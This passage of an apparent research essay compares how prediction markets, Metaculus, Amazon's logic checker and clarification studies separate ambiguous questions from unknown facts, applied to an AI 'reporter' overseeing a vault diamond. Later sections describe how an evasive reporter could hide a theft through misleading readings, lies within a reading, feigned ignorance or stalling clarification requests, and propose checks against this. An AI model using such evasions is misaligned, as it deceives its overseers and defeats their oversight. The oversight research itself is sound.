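The clause about credible reporting is harder to reconcile with the result. The Defiant counted a dozen news outlets that had called the outfit a suit. An organisation that appears to be the designer's communications agency also said people could call it a suit, though not a traditional one. If "consensus" means what most of the press reported, the rule favoured "Yes".

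The precedent is a stronger argument for "No". An identical market ended as "No" in May 2025 although, as Peaster notes, Zelenskyy had worn a similar black outfit while that market was open. DL News quoted the view that "nothing has changed" since that decision, and Polymarket Guide lists precedent and the resolution criteria among the defenders' arguments for the result. Treating similar clothes alike is reasonable, especially when people have bet assuming that voters will do so.

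It is hard to separate the influence of precedent from that of pay, because voters could also use the May decision to predict how others would probably vote. Both explanations predict a large majority for "No", so the vote shares cannot show which mattered more. A vote on the same question without penalties would be better evidence. UMA already holds such votes on its own governance so that people can express personal opinions without the threat of losing tokens, which implies that UMA itself expects penalties to influence how people vote.

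### Ambiguous questions and annulled ones

Metaculus, a platform where users estimate the probability of future events and are scored for accuracy, has two outcomes where Polymarket has "Unknown". Staff decide how each question ends. They choose "Ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened, for instance because news reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. They choose "Annulled" when the question itself is unclear, even though they know what happened.

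Metaculus introduced "Annulled" in April 2023 so that users could see why a question had no result. Before that, it used "Ambiguous" whether the problem lay in the reports or in the question's wording. For example, Metaculus (2022) asked whether another of its questions, about Russian troops in Kyiv, would end as ambiguous. The Kyiv question did, but users could not tell from the label alone which problem was the cause.

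Despite its name, "Ambiguous" now corresponds roughly to ignorance, and "Annulled" to indeterminacy. The match is inexact because Metaculus also annuls questions whose assumptions turn out to be false. For example, if it rains, staff annul a question about what will happen "if it doesn't rain".

Metaculus justifies both outcomes on grounds of fairness. If two forecasters read a question carefully and reasonably interpret it differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. This is close to requiring a witness. The suit market seems to qualify because the photographs were clear and the word "suit" had two reasonable meanings. But Metaculus follows the written criteria wherever it can, so its staff might have applied the word "otherwise" and chosen "No".

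Neither outcome counts towards a forecaster's score. The closest equivalent on Polymarket would be a refund, which the company has sometimes granted. Protos describes a market on government spending cuts in which Polymarket refunded losses after deciding that the website named in the rule was unreliable.

Leaving a question unscored can also distort forecasts. Metaculus gives the example of a question that can realistically end only as "Yes" or "Annulled". Forecasters are scored only if the answer is "Yes", so their best forecast is close to 100%, however unlikely the event is. Metaculus lists this problem among its reasons for annulling a question. Forecasters cannot annul a question themselves to avoid a bad score, but a reporter with a no-fact label could use the label that way.

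Better wording would prevent some of these cases, but writers cannot foresee them all. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model told the disputed markets from the others with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "suit" is clear enough for most clothes, and became a problem only when Zelenskyy wore that jacket. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a larger market stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace.

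### How far the comparison goes

Unlike an AI reporter, UMA's voters are people, and some may have had money on the result. The facts were also public, so journalists and bettors could look at photographs of the outfit and judge whether "Unknown" was a fair answer. An overseer who receives a no-fact label about a stolen diamond has no such photographs. The suit dispute therefore provides no evidence about whether a reporter with private information would misuse the label.

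This case is more informative about the opposite mistake, giving a definite answer to an indeterminate question. Overseers could cause this mistake by rewarding a reporter for agreeing with most human labellers or with other reporters. Wen and colleagues similarly measured how often five language models with web search agreed with UMA's decisions on 259 disputed markets. The best model agreed in 89.58% of them. Because the test counted UMA's decision as correct, a model that answered "Unknown" about the suit would have been marked wrong.

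*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes having language models settle ordinary cases and pass ambiguous ones to people. This would help only if those people could choose "Unknown" without a penalty for being in the minority. The same applies to people who label an AI reporter's training data.

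## Amazon's logic checker: an answer for each interpretation

Polymarket's "Unknown" pays the same amount whether the evidence is missing or a word is vague. Amazon sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's replies with a company's written rules. It returns a different result in each of those two cases, along with its supporting evidence. If the meaning of the text is in doubt, it returns rival interpretations and scenarios that distinguish them. The tool is the closest working example of a reporter that gives an answer for each precisification, or way of making the question exact.

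### From a staff handbook to logic

Automated Reasoning checks belong to Amazon Bedrock, a service on which companies build applications that use language models. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains how they work (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business). A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system turns it into a policy made of variables and rules. Each variable stands for one concept and has a description in plain English. AWS's parental-leave example has three variables: whether the employee works full-time, how many months the employee has worked, and whether the employee is eligible. One rule connects them:

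full-time and more than 12 months of service ⇒ eligible for parental leave

The checker tests the chatbot's answer to a question in two steps. First, several language models independently translate the question and the reply into logic, separating the premises (the facts assumed in the text) from the claim that needs checking. Then an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together, compares the premises and the claim with the policy. The solver's step is mathematically sound, so an unexpected result usually comes from a bad translation or a bad rule.

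The checker can return seven results. Amazon's paper on the system, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), gives the exact conditions for each.

| Result | Condition | Evidence the checker returns |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The policy and the premises imply the claim | The rules that prove it and a scenario in which it is true |
| INVALID | The policy and the premises imply that the claim is false | The rules that the claim breaks |
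| SATISFIABLE | They imply neither | `claimsTrueScenario` and `claimsFalseScenario`, one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree | `options`, up to two rival interpretations, and `differenceScenarios`, up to two cases that tell them apart |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the policy, or the policy contradicts itself | The conflicting rules |
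| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy has no variables for some or all of the text, such as a question about the weather | None |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or its translation exceeds the checker's limits | None |

Three of these results correspond to different reasons for not answering. SATISFIABLE means the answer depends on facts nobody has supplied, TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means it depends on what the words mean, and TOO_COMPLEX means the checker could not finish. TOO_COMPLEX is the closest to "I don't know", and it is fairly trustworthy because it depends on size and time limits that a program can measure. But Ling and colleagues' models had to explain their own abstentions, and nearly always attributed them to the question.

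### One parental-leave question

Suppose the policy has a second rule that full-time employees with 12 months of service or less are not eligible. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives this rule as a fix for policies that approve too much. Without it, a chatbot could tell a full-time employee with three months of service that they qualify, and the checker would only return SATISFIABLE, because the first rule covers who is eligible but not who isn't.

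Several employees now ask whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot tells each of them "yes".

| What the employee wrote | Translation of the premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, here for 18 months | Full-time = true, months = 18 | VALID |
| Full-time, here for 3 months | Full-time = true, months = 3 | INVALID |
| Here for 18 months | Months = 18 | SATISFIABLE |
| Full-time, started 14 months ago, spent three of those months on unpaid leave | Full-time = true, months = 14 or 11 | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |

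In the third case, the employee might work full-time in the scenario where the claim is true and part-time in the one where it is false. "Eligible" means the same in both. The employee can settle the matter by saying which kind of contract they have.

In the fourth case, the company knows the start date and the dates of the leave. One translation counts all the months since the employee started, which makes the claim true, and the other counts only the months worked, which makes it false. Looking up more records would not help, because somebody has to decide whether unpaid leave counts as service. These two interpretations form a witness, provided both are reasonable readings of the handbook. The two scenarios in the third case do not, because they differ in the facts and not in the meaning of a word.

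Amazon's paper includes a harder SATISFIABLE case, about a park with a complicated price list. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. Paying in cash with the full 40% discount costs $35.75 with tax, which is more than the visitor has. But visitors may also buy credit at 60 cents on the dollar, which limits the discount to 25%. Buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total to about $35.34, which is within the visitor's budget. The checker returned both scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly approved the chatbot's answer.

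This case also shows that SATISFIABLE doesn't always indicate a missing fact. The visitor can choose to buy credit, so if "can I visit?" means "is there a way to get in?", the answer is yes. The solver left the purchase open because the translation didn't specify whether they would.

The checker can evaluate only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note lets them hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker might return VALID, though it will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate. Similarly, a reporter that answers a question separately under each reading can cover only the readings that somebody has thought of.

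### What the accuracy figures measure

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced that the checks were available to all customers. The 99% figure in Amazon's paper is what An and colleagues call soundness, defined as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

They tested the checker on 563 question-and-answer pairs about official documents, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. An approval means a VALID result. The table compares three versions of the checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that judged the answers directly.

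| Method | Soundness | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| One translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |

The strictest version approved 179 answers, of which 10 were bad, or about one in 18. It failed to approve 962 of 1,131 good answers, and only 42.4% of all its decisions were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%, just as a reporter that always answers "ambiguous" never gives a false "yes".

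They argue that the trade-off is worthwhile because a wrong approval in banking or medicine does real harm, while the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the customer to a person. In this test they also used policies that no human had corrected. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of good answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The airline test had only 62 questions, and the people correcting the policy had seen about two thirds of them.

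None of these figures shows how often TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS is the right result. The test set contains answers that are valid, invalid, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to translate, but none that are ambiguous, and the scores treat every result other than VALID alike. In the table, requiring three translations to agree instead of using one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. Most of those 148 answers presumably came out as ambiguous because the translations disagreed, although people had marked them as correct.

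### When the checker's own failure looks like ambiguity

The checker detects ambiguity indirectly, by measuring how many of the translations agree. It returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS if the share falls below a threshold that the company sets. But translations can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the question.

AWS's troubleshooting guide lists several reasons why models may translate the same text differently. A policy may contain two variables for the same thing, such as "months of tenure" and "months of service", so that one model fills in the first and another the second. One model may translate "2 years" as 24 and another as 2, or "5%" as 5 and another as 0.05. The guide also covers questions that are themselves ambiguous, such as "Can they take leave?" when nobody has said who "they" are. The checker returns the same result in all these cases. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning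 policy best practices*, the most common cause is a vague or incomplete description of a variable, which is a fault in the company's policy, not in the employee's question.

An and colleagues found the same pattern when a language model used the checker's feedback to revise rejected answers. Within five rounds, 68.8% of SATISFIABLE answers became VALID, but only 24.6% of ambiguous ones did. Changing the policy worked better for the ambiguous answers, because the policy often lacked a variable or had two that overlapped.

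However, AWS ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as worse than INVALID, so a chatbot can't improve its result by being unclear. When a reply contains several claims, the worst result applies to the whole reply.

The attached interpretations also help people find the cause. If they differ only in which variable holds the number 24, an administrator can see that the policy needs fixing. If they differ over whether unpaid leave counts, the problem is in the company's rule. The design's main advantage for a reporter is that it shows this difference, which a bare label would not.

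AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool, introduced in June 2026, that reduces ambiguous results by automatically rewriting the variable descriptions. This is a sensible way to deal with "2 years" and "24 months", but it is riskier when the company's own rule is unclear. The airline's policy said that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if a flight left at least five hours late, but did not make clear whether people who took the flight anyway could claim. A new description that settled this would determine who gets a refund, and the administrator approving it might mistake it for a technical correction.

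### The same test on medical requirements

VERIMED, a research system for checking the written requirements of medical devices, uses disagreement between translations in much the same way. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied it to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translate each requirement into logic five times, with a setting that makes its outputs vary. For every pair of translations *a* and *b*, a solver then looked for a state of the machine that

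- satisfies *a* and violates *b*, or
- satisfies *b* and violates *a*.

If neither exists, the two translations are equivalent. If one does, the solver returns it as an example. In one case, the dialysis fluid's temperature range is 33°C to 40°C, and the translations disagree about whether the limits themselves are allowed, so the solver returns 33°C and 40°C. Two other requirements set different thresholds for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and the translations disagree about which threshold applies at exactly 200.

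The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. A model rewrote those 12 using the solver's examples. After that, all five translations of every requirement agreed.

That result shows the new wording is clear to the model, but not that it matches what the engineers meant. The model had no information about which limit is safe when it chose between "up to 40" and "below 40". Hall and Eiers say they do not directly measure whether a translation matches the original intention, and VERIMED passes each clarified requirement to a person for review.

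Agreement among the five translations is also weak evidence. Hall and Eiers note that a model tends to choose the most common reading of an ambiguous text, as Goloburda and colleagues found with ambiguous questions. If all five translations of an ambiguous requirement use the same reading, VERIMED treats the requirement as clear. Amazon uses several models, which may help, but models trained on similar text are likely to share many tendencies.

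Another of their experiments supports asking for concrete cases. A language model answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given state. When the model got no feedback, the solver accepted 55.4% of its final answers. Naming the requirements that an answer violated raised this to 80.0%, and adding a specific state in which the answer failed raised it to 98.5%. This experiment tested a model, but people will probably also find it easier to judge "these readings disagree at exactly 40°C" than "this requirement is ambiguous".

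### The rebuilt diamond, one reading at a time

A reporter can answer the diamond question the same way, by stating each reading of "the same diamond" and giving a probability for each, instead of one overall probability.

| Situation | Same atoms in the same arrangement | Unbroken existence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine rebuilt the diamond, and the predictor tracked every atom | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.505 |
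| Somebody may have swapped the diamond for a fake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The atoms are the original ones, but the predictor has lost track of whether a machine took them apart | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Somebody has certainly swapped the diamond | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first two averages are almost equal, but they come from very different answers. For the rebuilt diamond, the reporter is nearly certain on each reading, and the only open question is which reading the overseer wants. For the possible fake, choosing a reading doesn't help, so the overseer should send for the jeweller. The third situation mixes ignorance with indeterminacy, and a single label would hide one of them. A museum that cares about the diamond's history has to investigate further, but an insurer who cares only about the atoms does not.

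Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, puts a number on the difference. An even chance of "yes" or "no" has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. For the rebuilt diamond, the average answer of 0.505 has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. Within the two readings it is 0.14 and 0.19 bits, or 0.17 on average. So

1.00 bit in total − 0.17 within the readings = 0.83 bits due to the choice of reading.

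For the possible fake, all of the 1 bit remains within each reading, and the choice of reading accounts for nothing.

This calculation gives both readings equal weight, but nothing in the meaning of "same" fixes the weights. If "the same atoms" gets a weight of 0.9, the average rises to 0.885 and the part of the uncertainty due to the choice of reading falls to 0.37 bits, although neither the stone nor the language has changed. It is better to avoid weights and look directly for readings that give opposite answers. For example, overseers could accept that a question is indeterminate only if the reporter states two admissible readings, one that gives "yes" a probability of at least 0.95 and another that gives it at most 0.05. The rebuilt diamond passes this test and the possible fake fails it, whatever the weights.

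### Why overseers should require a witness

To check a bare no-fact label, overseers would have to know what happened to the diamond. With a witness, the reporter supplies the facts, and people judge whether each reading is a fair way to use the words.

People can judge which interpretations are acceptable without knowing the facts of the case. To decide whether "the same diamond" can mean "made of the same atoms in the same arrangement", an overseer needs to know how people talk about diamonds, but not whether there was a theft. The judgment depends on the noun. The same reading isn't acceptable for "the same dog", because a dog replaces its atoms as it eats and breathes.

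This also lets overseers approve readings before any question comes up, much as Amazon's customers write descriptions of their variables in advance and then apply them to every employee. For diamonds, a panel could agree on a short list of readings of "the same", and the reporter would have to choose its witness from that list or ask the panel to add a reading. The panel would not need to know which case prompted the request, and if it isn't told, it can't choose a reading to get the verdict it prefers in that case.

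Overseers can require a witness whichever theory of vagueness they hold, because even on Williamson's view, a witness indicates that the wording is the obstacle.

### How a witness can mislead

A panel will easily reject a far-fetched reading from an evasive reporter, such as "the same diamond" meaning "whatever stone the owner believes to be the original". But if a thief has replaced the diamond with a real one of equal size and quality, the reporter could say that the stone is the same in kind but a different object. Both readings are ordinary English, because people also use "the same" for things of the same kind, as when two guests arrive in the same dress.

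In that case the overseers can still discover the theft if they read the answers as well as the label, because the witness includes the statement that the object on the pedestal is not the one that was there before.

The purpose of a question can also rule out readings. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example of the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which a language model proposes four translations. The weakest accepts any valid credentials. The next requires both computers to prove their identity with certificates. The two strictest also require certificates, but one adds a signed token and the other an approved network address. If the service handles credit cards on an open network and must follow the card industry's security standard, only the version with certificates and a token fits, so the rule is no longer ambiguous.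 If the context requires only two independent layers of protection, either of the two strictest versions is enough, but it remains unclear whether a different second layer would also be acceptable. Similarly, if an overseer asks about the diamond to find out whether there was a theft, "the same in kind" is no longer a reasonable reading.

A false answer within a reading is harder to handle. After a theft, the reporter could claim that a machine had rebuilt the original stone, and output 0.98 and 0.03. Both readings are on the panel's list, so the witness looks valid. The requirement doesn't prevent this lie, because each reading is a clear question, and getting honest answers to clear questions is the problem that Christiano and colleagues set out to solve. But the lie commits the reporter to specific claims. If the stone on the pedestal is glass, a jeweller can refute the claim about the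 atoms in minutes. Overseers should therefore check some of the answers within readings, even when they accept that the original question has no answer, and investigate any report that a machine has taken the diamond apart.

The reporter could instead feign ignorance and output 0.5 on every reading. This produces no witness, so the overseers treat the question as clear and send the jeweller. The reporter still hides what it knows, but the overseers no longer stop looking, so the reporter gains less by evading the question.

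Some words have too many readings to list. "Pretty full" could mean at least 60% full, at least 61%, or any of infinitely many thresholds in between. A witness needs only two of these readings, and they are easy to find because the thresholds are ordered. A glass that is pretty full on a strict reading is also pretty full on every looser one. So the reporter needs to check only the strictest and loosest admissible readings. If both give the same answer, so does every reading in between.

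Acar and Goldweber use the same idea for translations that cannot all be ranked from strictest to loosest. A solver works out which translations imply which others. One search then finds the loosest translations that still guarantee what the rule requires, and another finds the strictest ones that the rule itself guarantees. A formula describes exactly which cases fall between the two and so remain open. If the language model proposes poor translations, more cases remain open, but the result stays safe as long as another language model, which judges each step, never wrongly approves one. In a study of 20 AWS security rules, experts found every result safe, whereas taking the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases. In a larger set of 152 rules, Acar and Goldweber found at least three unsafe results.

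An overseer could apply this to the SmartVault by approving a plan only if "the diamond is still there" gets a "yes" on the strictest admissible reading. That fails when no reading is the strictest. For example, neither "same atoms" nor "unbroken existence" is stricter than the other, because a stone can keep its atoms and lose its continuity, or slowly exchange its atoms without ever ceasing to exist. A question containing ten such words with two readings each has 1,024 combinations of readings. A reporter may miss a pair that gives different answers, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the question is clear. If it does find a pair, one of the two may be the only odd reading out of a thousand. The overseers can guard against this by choosing the reading that suits their purpose and asking for the answer on that reading.

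Finally, "admissible" is vague. Most people would accept 70% as a threshold for "pretty full" and reject 20%, but they may disagree about 55%. Requiring a witness doesn't remove this circularity, which Field objected to, but it does change which judgments have to be right. A panel of ten could accept a reading only if at least nine members agree. Some questions that have no answer would then count as clear, and an honest reporter would have to answer "I don't know" or choose a side. The overseers would sometimes investigate for nothing, but that is safer than treating a question that has an answer as if it had none.

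A strict panel works less well when people also disagree about which readings are acceptable. For the suit market, the panel would have to decide whether "a matching jacket and trousers" is an acceptable definition of a suit, and many bettors would have fought over that just as hard. Paying members for agreeing with the majority would give them the same incentive as UMA's voters, who gained by predicting one another's votes. A fixed fee and a secret vote would work better.

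The readings can be vague too. "The same atoms in the same arrangement" settles the case of a perfect reconstruction, but not one where the machine lost one atom in a thousand. The reporter can then state a more exact reading, such as "at least 99% of the atoms", which the panel has to judge. Not every word has to be exact, because a witness only has to settle the case at hand.

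## Asking the user what the question means

Amazon's checker lists the interpretations of an unclear text and leaves a person to choose between them. A reporter could ask the overseer to choose during the conversation. If the overseer asks whether the rebuilt diamond is the same one as before, the reporter would ask whether "the same" means made of the same atoms or existing without interruption, then give one short answer in the intended sense. For this to work, the reporter has to recognize which questions have several meanings and ask about only those.

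### How rarely language models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches that human annotators sorted into ambiguous and clear. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, the models answered the questions, and another model checked whether each reply asked the user for clarification. In a separate test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

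| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

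No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Haiku reached 4.9%, but it did so slightly more often on clear questions. When the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages, Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4% and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it, and suggest that training rewards direct answers. The table supports only part of this. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent, but Qwen called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones. If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about half of the clear ones. The prompt also told the models to answer directly, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

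Newer models do little better. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked essential information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases. The researchers then trained a model to ask by deleting details from complete requests, such as one for a five-bullet summary of the economic implications, and rewarding questions that led a simulated user to reveal them. The trained model recovered missing information on over 88% of the vague requests and did not ask too often about complete ones.

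Training can make a model ask clarifying questions, but this method assumes that the user already has a complete request in mind. Someone who asks about the rebuilt diamond may never have thought about which kind of sameness matters, so there may be no intended meaning for a clarifying question to uncover.

Simply telling a model to ask works less well. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had GPT-5.4 talk to simulated users who each had one meaning in mind. On AmbigQA questions, it averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions and 0.12 repeated questions per conversation. When the prompt told it to ask about any ambiguity it detected, wrong assumptions fell to 0.28, but repeated questions rose to 1.83 and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

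### Signals of ambiguity inside a model

A model's internal state may be a better guide than its replies to whether a question is ambiguous. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They averaged each model's representations over all the tokens of a question and trained a linear probe to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, the probe was right 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 48% to 60% for earlier detection methods.

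The researchers then added random noise to the neurons (single numbers in the representation) that had the largest weights in the probe. Adding noise to one neuron in Mistral and Gemma, or three in Llama, was enough to make accuracy drop sharply. New probes that read only these neurons were still right 89% to 92% of the time.

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, the team took ambiguous questions that the models had answered outright and shifted the neurons' values towards those found when a model abstains. Llama then abstained on 52.0% of the AmbigQA questions, Mistral on 18.0% and Gemma on 13.2%. The opposite shift made Llama answer 56.2% of the questions on which it had abstained.

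Each clear question was an ambiguous one with details added, such as "the NBA All-Star game" in place of "the All-Star game", so the neurons may partly respond to how detailed a question is. The probes classed 89% to 99% of 1,000 quiz questions as clear, but quiz questions tend to be detailed too.

A bigger problem for a reporter is that the researchers counted two different kinds of reply after the shift as abstentions. Before the shift, Gemma named the current prime minister of Iraq when asked who he was. Afterwards it claimed ignorance, replying that it had no access to real-time information. Mistral instead addressed the meaning of a question about men's world cups, replying that the answer depended on the context.

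Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared ambiguity and missing knowledge as causes of abstention in small models. For ambiguity, they used pairs of questions such as when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year. For missing knowledge, they replaced real names with invented ones. In Qwen3-4B, the internal directions that separate each kind of pair were mostly distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. But moving the model's state against the ambiguity direction also made it abstain less on questions with invented names. Developers who used such a direction to make a reporter ask for clarification more often might also change how it reports ignorance.

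### When ignorance hides an ambiguity

A model can usefully ask which meaning a user intends only if it knows there is more than one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film cannot tell that the question is ambiguous.

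Tang and colleagues therefore define two sets for each question. *W* contains every answer that is correct under some reading, and *M* contains the answers in *W* that a particular model can give. A question is ambiguous in the world if *W* has at least two members, and ambiguous for the model if *M* does. The Jungle Book question is ambiguous in the world because *W* has two members, but it is not ambiguous for the model that knows one film, because *M* has only one.

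To estimate *M*, they propose a method called CircleClar:

1. Ask the model six times to list all plausible answers, and pool the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this would be the only correct answer.
3. Put the rewritten question to the model ten times, and keep the answer if it comes back more often than any other and at least six times.

For "Sterling Holloway", the rewritten question might be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?", and a model that knows the film will return the same name. The model is less likely to return an actor who was listed by mistake, because no accurate version of the question has that actor as its answer.

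In this method, a valid clarification must have a single answer, and that answer must also be correct for the original question under some reading. Two clarifications with the same answer count as one.

Tang and colleagues tested four models on 100 questions whose answers they had checked by hand. With GPT-5.4-mini, an average of 82% of the answers CircleClar kept were in *M*, and CircleClar found 75% of the answers in *M*. The corresponding figures for an older method adapted to the same task were 69% and 76%. CircleClar had the best combined score in seven of twelve tests across three datasets, though with GPT-5.5 the older method did better on the 100 hand-checked questions. On another 100 questions with only one correct answer, CircleClar got the whole set right for 67% to 84% of them, depending on the model.

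They then use the size of the set to choose a response. If the set is empty, the model abstains. If it contains one answer, the model gives it, and if it contains two or more, the model asks the user what the question means. This rule generally led to better choices when applied to CircleClar's estimate than when the model was just given the rule in its prompt.

This rule would be risky for a reporter. A model that knows only the 2016 film answers "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the cartoon gets a wrong answer without any warning. Similarly, a reporter might know that the diamond's atoms are the original ones, but not whether a machine took them apart. It could then answer on only one reading, so under the rule it would reply "yes, the same diamond", and the overseer would never learn that part of the question was still open. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that *M* leaves out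 readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A reporter should state these readings too, and say "I don't know" for each.

A model that does not know the answer can also ask about an ambiguity that does not exist. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from a model, showed them to the same model, and had it decide whether to answer, abstain or ask for clarification. When the ten answers named different actors for one role, the model sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the difference and asked which one the user meant. With this method, 55% to 64% of the questions the models asked about were ambiguous, depending on the model. Choosing at random would have done about as well, since 58.5% of all the questions were ambiguous.

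A reporter can ask a pointless question without being evasive. If its guesses about whether an item is fake keep changing, it may think this is because the word "fake" is unclear and ask the overseer to define it.

### How a reporter can misuse a request

An evasive reporter can exploit the same habit. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, the predictor's computation represents the theft, and the overseer asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The reporter asks whether "on the pedestal" includes a diamond inside the glass case on top of it. The overseer says yes, and the reporter then asks whether "still" allows for a brief removal for cleaning. The overseer can sensibly answer both questions, but neither answer matters because the diamond is no longer in the building.

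Asking the user what a question means is harder to penalise than a wrong answer or a false no-fact label, because the reporter has made no claim. Each request may also look careful. Limiting the reporter to one request per question would save time, but the reporter could make that request and then output that there is no fact of the matter.

People know that politicians sometimes ask what a question means to avoid answering it. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a contest to classify answers from US presidential interviews. The scheme groups requests for clarification with open refusals and claims of ignorance in a class called "clear non-reply". Some of those requests are presumably honest, but the interviewer still has no answer at that point.

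A reporter could also ask a question that the overseer cannot answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, gives the example "What is the internal state of the cache manager?", which typical users cannot be expected to know. In the SmartVault, before answering a question about theft, a reporter might ask whether somebody disabled the third camera. The reporter should supply that fact itself and ask the overseer only what they mean.

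### Answering every possible reply in advance

Overseers can prevent most of this by requiring the reporter, before it asks what a question means, to list the possible replies and the answer it would give after each. It may ask only if those answers differ.

Suppose an overseer asks, "Did anyone enter the vault last night?" The reporter has reason to ask whether "anyone" includes a machine someone steers from outside.

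| What the predictor represents | Answer if only people count | Answer if remote-controlled machines count | Request allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber outside steered a drone that took the diamond | No | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walked in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody and nothing entered | No | No | No |
| Too little to tell | Don't know | Don't know | No |

If a robber walked in, the reporter can't stall by asking what "anyone" means, because it has already answered "yes" on both readings. If it doesn't know the answer, the overseer sees that defining "anyone" would not help and sends a guard to look. Under the rule, the reporter's request for clarification includes its answer on each reading. When those answers are opposite, they provide the evidence that overseers would require for a no-fact label.

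In the drone case, the overseer learns from the reporter's question that a machine got in, and may not need to reply. Asking is still useful if the overseer meant something that is not on the list. The overseer might reply, "I wanted to know whether anything touched the diamond", which the reporter might not have foreseen and which is a better question than the original.

The reporter also has to commit itself before it hears the reply. Otherwise it could infer from the reply what the overseer believes and adjust its answer to match, as the human simulator would.

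If the answers are probabilities, the rule needs a minimum gap, perhaps 0.3. Otherwise a reporter could satisfy it with answers of 0.50 and 0.51. The gap can be smaller than the one a witness requires. For the diamond with original atoms and an unknown history, answers of 0.98 and 0.5 make it worth asking which reading the overseer cares about, though they don't show that the question is indeterminate.

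CircleClar suggests a way to check the table. In a separate conversation, overseers can put each reworded question to the reporter and see whether it gives the answer it stated in advance. This would catch answers that the reporter made up on the spot, but not a lie that it repeats. Tang and colleagues say their method has the same difficulty with factual errors that a model makes consistently.

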